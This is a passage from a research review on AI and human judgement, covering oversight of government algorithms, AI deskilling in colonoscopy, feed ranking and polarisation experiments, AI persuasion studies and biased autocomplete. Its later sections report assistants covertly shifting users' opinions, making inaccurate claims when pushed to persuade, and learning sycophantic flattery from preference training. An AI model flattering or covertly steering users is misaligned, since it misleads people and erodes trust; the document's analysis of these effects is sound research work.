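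One of the study's own figures supports this worry. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations even with the software, less than the 28.4 per cent earlier without it. That difference could be chance. If it is real, a change in patients or workload would explain both falls, whereas a loss of skill would explain this one only if the software failed to make up for it.

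It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or attention. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills are unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in so short a time. That is a fair point, but it counts equally against the idea that three months of using AI eroded their skills. The doctors may instead have been less vigilant on days when the software was off.

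A trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse than at the start.

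The Norwegian trial is also small, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so it can't rule out a modest decline. But its results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish one, unless the measures or the two systems differ in an important way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, signed a reply to critics of the Polish one that described it as designed to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

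In one of the letters that prompted that reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing a skill isn't always harmful, because a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can spend more attention on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do next. They think the loss becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it would need if the software failed or misled people.

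### Green's case against oversight rules

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts about human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that most of them rely on abilities people don't have. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, and an agency can get around these rules by adding an employee who approves everything. Others require that officials have discretion to override a recommendation. But American judges often use that discretion to jail people whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

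The strictest rules require "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the system, understands it and considers other evidence. Green finds little support for these requirements either. In experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of that bias.

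Green thinks such rules can be worse than useless because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany decisions judges would have made anyway. If it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and then its flaws are still a concern even though judges have discretion. The rules also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it, who end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

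Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Green says that if officials trust a system so little that they want staff to override it constantly, they should fix it or stop using it.

Defenders of oversight can point to a study that Green himself cites. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare workers who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool while a technical fault was causing it to show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families and experience in the job, which participants in online experiments usually lack. So people can sometimes catch errors, at least when they have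 information the software lacks.

The value of oversight also depends on what it is compared with. If the law requires an official to decide, the alternative to an official with software is an official without it, and the official with software usually makes better decisions. Green could accept this, since he asks agencies for evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions, but he could not accept it as a defence of a system too unreliable to use by itself.

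Counting errors also requires an agreed right answer. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may be protecting a witness, which the score doesn't account for. A departure from the score therefore isn't automatically a mistake, though this doesn't excuse overrides that are harsher for Black defendants. And people who want a human to decide, so that a claimant has someone to argue with and hold responsible, may accept a few more errors.

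These replies support Green's demand for evidence about the particular staff and system, but none of them justifies a rule that merely requires a person to be present. His proposal has a practical problem, though, because an agency can't know how its caseworkers will use a system until they have used it. So public approval would probably have to begin with a limited trial.

### Designs for joint decisions

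Most experiments have tested an arrangement in which the machine recommends and the person decides, so other arrangements may work better. One is to make the person commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people who were using AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. People least liked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

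Asking people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's also takes time, which removes much of a busy office's reason for buying the software. It may also replace one bias with another, because Logg and colleagues found that people rate their own estimates too highly. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice.

Sending people only the uncertain cases saves time and can still reduce errors. Suppose the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 70 of them are among the 200 decisions it marks as uncertain. A reviewer who decides those 200 herself and gets 80 per cent right makes 40 errors. With the 30 errors in the other 800 decisions, the total falls from 100 to 70. The reviewer's 80 per cent is lower than the system's overall accuracy of 90 per cent, but higher than the 65 per cent it achieves on the cases she gets.

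A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested something similar. Normally two radiologists read each scan. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) had software score the scans of about 40,000 women for risk, so that two radiologists read only the highest-risk scans and one read the rest. Compared with standard reading of a similar group, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found at least as many cancers. A person still looked at every scan. The radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the results can't be credited to the sorting alone.

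With this arrangement, nobody examines the errors the system makes with high confidence. The wolf-detecting program that relied on snow would label a husky in snow a wolf with high confidence, and would never refer the photograph to a person. In the example above, 30 people would get a wrong decision that no official had seen. An agency can check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions to estimate how many are wrong, but that uses up some of the time it saved. Reviewers who see only hard cases may also forget what an ordinary case looks like.

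Few experiments have tested Fitts's idea of giving people and machines separate parts of a task. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their results were promising but inconclusive. In the newer set of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts. They warn that this is only an association, since tasks that divide neatly may differ in other ways. Dividing the work also means that nobody checks the parts the machine does badly.

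Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to preserve their skills. For the same purpose, van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance both with and without it. Nobody appears to have tested whether practice without AI preserves skill in colonoscopy. Doctors in the Polish study did nearly half their examinations without the software after it was introduced. If their skills really declined, ordinary work without the AI was not enough to prevent it, and they may have needed deliberate training with feedback.

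Patients may also be harmed when doctors practice without AI. In a pooled analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If that is right, for every hundred patients examined without AI, doctors would find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with it. Practicing on simulators would avoid this harm, but the hospital would have to give its doctors time away from patients to do so.

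## How recommender systems influence belief and behaviour

A recommender system only decides what its users see first and what they will probably never reach. Unlike a doctor who can disagree with advice from software, they have nothing to override. If the system influences them, it does so before they start deliberating.

### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens a social media app, the software first gathers candidate posts, usually from accounts she follows and from others it expects her to respond to. It then predicts how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, including replying, reposting and lingering for at least two minutes. The software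 multiplies each predicted chance by a weight that people at the company have chosen, adds up the results and shows the posts in order of their totals.

Suppose post A is a photograph of a neighbour's puppy, and post B is a provocative remark about immigration. The software predicts that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.05. If a like and a reply each have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so she sees the puppy first. If the company gives replies a weight of 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so she sees the immigration post first. B ranks above A whenever a reply has more than 1.5 times the weight of a like.

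A recommender system can promote arguments over pleasant content even if nobody at the company intends it to. An engineer might increase the weight on replies because she wants users to talk to each other. But an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one unless somebody builds a system that distinguishes them.

The user's response becomes training data. If she replies to B, the software will predict more replies to similar posts and rank them higher. If she never scrolls down to A, the software gets no evidence of how she would have responded. Her behaviour partly reflects what the software showed her, so this is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. People who write posts also notice which posts get attention, and may write more like them.

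### What engagement ranking shows people

A ranking algorithm could affect what people see, what they do, what they believe, and how they feel about political opponents, and it could have some of these effects without the others. For example, it could fill a feed with angry posts without changing anyone's opinion, or win a politician new followers without making those followers dislike the politician's rivals.

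The evidence is strongest for effects on what people see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The selected tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and after reading the tweets, people felt somewhat worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

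For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. The gap between what people click on and what they value, as in the celebrity divorce example, therefore seems to exist on real platforms, at least for politics.

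The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, so the study can't show whether those feelings lasted. To find out, researchers have to change people's feeds for longer and ask about their general attitudes.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of such experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The first results appeared in July 2023. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, thought Meta had still set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent. He considered the studies rigorous, however, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election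 Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave consenting users a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw fewer posts containing slurs or other uncivil language. Yet the experiment detected no change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters).

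In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) adjusted Facebook's algorithm to rank posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. The study had 23,377 participants, including a control group whose feeds stayed the same. Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. The adjustment had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

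A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent, but also cut political news by more than half, according to Scimex, a science news site. Participants ended up knowing less about the news and were about as polarised as before.

Some researchers later argued that the control group in the newest-first experiment had not seen Facebook's normal feed. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to try to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system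 might have produced different results, but their paper did not report the break-glass changes.

The dispute mainly concerns the finding that Facebook's algorithm showed people 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed did. If the temporary changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall and affected the algorithmic feed throughout the experiment, Facebook's normal algorithm would still have shown about 22 per cent less than the newest-first feed. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers measured untrustworthiness differently and the periods don't match exactly.

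The dispute also affects how to interpret the experiment's finding that attitudes didn't change. The experiment compared a newest-first feed with an algorithm that Meta had made unusually cautious, so it can't show how the normal algorithm affects attitudes in an ordinary month.

### Two experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) without needing the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and marked the post as hostile if it contained at least four. The experiment lasted ten days,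 and the researchers changed the feeds for the last seven.

In one group, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that people saw about 91 per cent fewer of them than a control group did. They later rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate trial, people who saw more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, but the estimates are imprecise. For the first group, the plausible range is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it could not measure how long the warmer feelings lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

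Most participants didn't notice that their feed had changed. The changes had no measurable effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones got no more than moderate ones. This complicates the popular view that hostility spreads because people are drawn to it, though a year earlier Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile tweets.

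Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied the algorithm as X ran it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About 76 per cent of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest had chosen newest-first.

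Among people who had chosen newest-first, switching to the algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on newest-first to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An overall index of these attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change detectably.

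The reverse switch, from the algorithm to newest-first order, had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though that comparison included about 3,760 people and the other only about 1,200.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27 per cent more often than the newest-first feed did, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts appear in their newest-first feed too, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect.

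This explanation is plausible, but people who choose a newest-first feed may also differ from those who accept the default, for example in how much they want to control what they see, and may react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't account for unrecorded traits. The effects also seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed their views.

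### Why the results differ

If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the newest-first experiment of 2020 should have tested turning the algorithm on rather than off. Its participants had already used Facebook or Instagram with the algorithm on, and had presumably followed pages and joined groups it had shown them. Turning it off for three months could leave their attitudes unchanged even if it had helped to form them.

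The experiments also differed in what they changed. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from people and pages on the user's own side, most of which had nothing to do with politics. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds and then removed the hostile posts. They suspect that hostile content polarises people whichever side it comes from, which would explain why changing the sources had so little effect.

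Another difficulty is that an experiment changes only one person's feed. Her friends still see the usual posts and discuss and share them with her, and politicians and activists still write for the same audience. If algorithms influence politics mainly by changing what people write and what the people around them are angry about, both the treated and control groups experience that influence, so comparing them can't reveal it.

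The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) notes that the three feed experiments of 2020 found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while it rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over forty years. When participants answered the survey, they had been seeing roughly 15 per cent less political content on Facebook for about six weeks. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments measure, and concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused the entire rise.

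That conclusion doesn't quite follow from his own numbers. Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between about a quarter and a little over half of the rise. But he is right that an effect too small to detect in one person over six weeks could still matter across a country over a decade.

Cunningham nonetheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan views. Many other countries where social media is widely used have not become steadily more polarised. This evidence doesn't show that feeds have no effect now.

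The 2020 experiments don't establish that algorithms are politically harmless, especially since a similar experiment on X found that switching an algorithm on changed people's opinions. But the X experiment found no effect on hostility between the parties, which critics most often blame on algorithms. The experiment on hostile posts did find such an effect, but it was small and came from a ranking the researchers had designed themselves.

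### Filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the idea that personalised software surrounds people with information they already agree with. Nyhan and colleagues partly tested this idea using data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. They found that the typical user got 50.4 per cent of the content they saw from like-minded sources, 14.7 per cent from sources with the opposite leaning, and the rest from sources with no clear leaning. About one user in five got more than 75 per cent from like-minded sources.

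Facebook users therefore saw much more content from their own side than from the other, but few saw their own side almost exclusively. The figures don't show how much of the imbalance the algorithm caused. People choose their friends and the pages they follow, so they would see a lopsided selection however the posts were ranked.

Iyer reports that when the newest-first experiment turned off Facebook's algorithm, the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. The algorithm had therefore been showing people somewhat more of both. If it had been hiding opposing views, turning it off should have increased their share.

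Political news looks more segregated. Iyer summarises another of the 2020 studies, which followed news links among 208 million American users. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and even less in what they clicked on or shared. The study concluded that the algorithm and users' behaviour both contributed to the separation. Audiences for pages and groups were more divided than those for friends' posts, probably because people pick their groups by politics more than they pick their friends that way.

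Defenders of algorithms sometimes say that people create their own bubbles. Milli and colleagues note evidence for this on YouTube, where viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations. But the experiment on X makes it harder to separate users' choices from the algorithm's influence, because a user who chooses to follow an activist might never have heard of him if the algorithm had not shown her his posts.

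### A feed without profiling

The EU requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to let people opt out of personalised ranking. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, these platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour.

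The article doesn't specify the alternative. A newest-first feed of the accounts a person follows is the obvious candidate, but a list of the day's most popular posts, identical for everyone, would apparently also comply. That list could contain as much angry content as the personalised feed, because the company could still rank it by engagement.

The best evidence on newest-first feeds comes from American research from 2020 and 2023, and it is mixed. On Facebook, the newest-first feed contained less uncivil language but more content from untrustworthy sources. On X, news organisations supplied about 27 per cent of posts in the newest-first feed, compared with 11 per cent in the algorithmic feed. Neither experiment found that turning the algorithm off changed people's political attitudes.

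The option's effect also depends on who uses it. When X offered both feeds in 2023, only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using newest-first. They were slightly older and more likely to have been to college than the rest. People who give the least thought to how their feed works will probably benefit least from an option they must find and turn on. If algorithms mainly influence people by leading them to follow new accounts, the option would also help new users more than long-standing ones. A regulator could address both problems by making the unprofiled feed the default, which Article 38 does not require.

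This evidence gives little reason to expect Article 38 to reduce polarisation. But some people may object to a company predicting their behaviour regardless of how it affects their politics, and the option is useful to them as soon as they turn it on.

### Letting users choose the ranking

User-chosen ranking would let people say what they want to see more or less of, rather than only turn profiling on or off. Milli and colleagues simulated a simple version by selecting, from the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, the ten that the person most wanted to see. These selections were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's feed.

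However, people's choices removed attacks on their own side but left about as many on the other side, and they also removed tweets by political opponents. Letting people choose for themselves may therefore create something closer to a filter bubble than the algorithm did. The researchers then tried using hostility to break ties, putting the less hostile tweet first when a user wanted two equally. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without showing people more from their own side.

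Twenty tweets are a small pool, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them. A system with thousands of candidates might find posts by opponents that people would be glad to read. It would also need to know what users want, and platforms rarely learn this because few people answer surveys or press the "not interested" button.

People's ratings of posts may also be a poor guide to how well those posts inform them. Researchers in Copenhagen and Germany showed 1,000 Americans feeds of three short posts and measured their beliefs on six topics before and after. Feeds that favoured posts popular with a person's own political side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of any ranking in the study. Participants still rated those posts as more insightful, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*.

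Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets outsiders build alternative feeds for its users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment that used this feature during the 2024 US election. According to a published summary, researchers assigned 2,000 partisan users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. After the election, an engagement-based feed contained 23.1 per cent more moralising, emotional or "us against them" content than a newest-first feed. The third feed, which gave less weight to extreme users, contained somewhat less of this content than the engagement-based feed. People enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before, but the feed did not significantly reduce hostility. The study shows that outsiders can build workable alternatives, but it does not show which ones people would pick, because participants did not choose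 their feeds.

### Ranking by approval across divides

Another proposal, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose 80 per cent of left-wing readers and 10 per cent of right-wing readers approve of post C, while 40 per cent of each group approve of post D. If the two groups are the same size, C has the higher average approval, at 45 per cent compared with 40 per cent for D. But a feed that ranks each post by its approval in the group that likes it less puts D first, because D scores 40 per cent and C only 10. Some software for public consultations uses a similar idea to find statements that opposing groups agree on.

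In the largest test so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 Americans around the 2024 election and used a browser extension to change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment ran for six months, although three of the five new rankings started late. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

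Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

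An effect of 0.03 is about the smallest that the 2020 experiments could have detected, so the new result doesn't contradict them. Both are compatible with feeds having a small effect on hostility that only very large studies can find.

The support for bridging itself is weaker than the overall result suggests. When the researchers looked at each ranking separately, only two reduced polarisation significantly. One moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and the other added news. The ranking based on approval by both parties, which is closest to the original proposal, did not have a significant effect. But only about 1,400 people used each ranking, so the differences between the rankings could easily be due to chance.

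In the three-post experiment, bridging, which ranks posts by approval across the divide, increased agreement between liberals and conservatives only in some cases. A different ranking, which favoured posts likely to make the group's judgements more accurate, succeeded in doing so. Agreement and accuracy can conflict, since a true claim that one party strongly rejects would rank low under bridging. Bridging might also favour bland posts over unpopular criticism that later proves right. Somebody would have to decide which divides count, and a ranking built around Republicans and Democrats could ignore a minority that both parties dislike.

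Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would also cover phones and people would start writing posts that rank well. This is plausible, but it depends on network-wide effects that no experiment on individuals has measured. Writers might equally learn to make partisan posts sound conciliatory.

Platforms appear to lose little by using the new rankings, which reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying that he doesn't know why the platforms differed. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that users found the change a relief.

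Even a small cost may stop a company whose revenue depends on attention from changing its recommender system. Meta's temporary changes in 2020 appear to have reduced the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later withdrew the changes for the sake of growth.

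## How assistants influence opinion and judgement

A feed can only rearrange what other people have written, but an assistant writes something new for each user. If a tenant wants to know whether rent control works, a feed might put an article about it near the top. An assistant can make the case in a paragraph and respond if she objects that her own rent has doubled. She can also ask an assistant, but not a feed, to judge whether she or her landlord is in the right.

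An assistant might change users' opinions because someone instructed it to. It might also favor one side without anyone intending it to, and shift users' opinions toward that side while helping them write. Or it might simply agree with users and leave them more confident in their views than they should be.

### What makes an assistant persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on deliberate persuasion, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared these new ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.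 An effect of ten points therefore means that average agreement was ten points higher, not that a tenth of the participants switched sides.

Talking with a model moved people's opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's existing opinion and the reasons for it, increased the effect by less than half a point on average, which is much less than many people fear.

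Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could make a bigger difference, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built software that compared at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore build its own persuasive model, without the restrictions that large companies place on theirs.

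The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Models given this instruction moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than this second group, as did models told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences.

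The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professionals. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points and about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

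The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

Other research is less clear about whether conversation is more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that effectiveness depends on how the models are used, though conversation may have an advantage. The experiments in *Science* probably deserve more weight on this question, because they were large enough to detect a difference of three or four points, which a smaller study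 could easily miss.

### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of newer models and several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human persuader.

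The researchers then spent eight hours coaching 43 of the debaters. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from volume rather than any special insight into people. The experiment may have exaggerated this advantage a little, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

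People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over a control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The donations were real money, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing one's vote or setting up a monthly payment.

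Most of the influence wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the newer study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

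A single conversation therefore has little effect after most of a year. But a campaign only needs the effect to last until polling day, so it could hold its conversations in the final week. It could also hold several with the same voter, though nobody yet knows whether their effects would add up.

### Suggestions that steer the writer

Most people use an assistant for something other than debate, such as writing an email while it offers to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Independent judges found that these people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and their answers to a survey afterwards did too.

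Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Their summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not realise this, and the suggestions had more effect than the same kind of argument in static text.

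AI autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The shift appeared even among the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of the suggestions. This group was not random, since participants chose what to accept, but people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than others do, which would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. Suggestions therefore seem to affect people even when they don't adopt the assistant's words.

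Neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected warnings to help, because they help people resist misinformation. The result suggests that a company can't rely on a line of small print about possible bias to protect users' opinions.

The researchers chose the assistant's bias in both studies, so the results show what a biased assistant can do but don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are. But if a widely used assistant does lean one way on an issue, it will lean that way for everyone who uses it. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

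### Why approval rewards flattery

Training an assistant on which answers people prefer can reward flattery, because people often like to hear that they are right. This can lead to what researchers call *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of merit.

Suppose people comparing a flattering answer with a candid one choose the flattering one 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The developer trains a scoring program to predict such choices, then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the standard mathematics, if the assistant initially gave the two answers equally often, its odds of flattering after training are 1.5 to the power 1/*β*, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant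 flatters almost every time even though the raters only mildly preferred flattery.

This is the same problem as the news app's, with approval as the proxy instead of clicks. A developer can counter it, for example by telling raters to penalise empty praise, but has to notice it first, and users are unlikely to complain.

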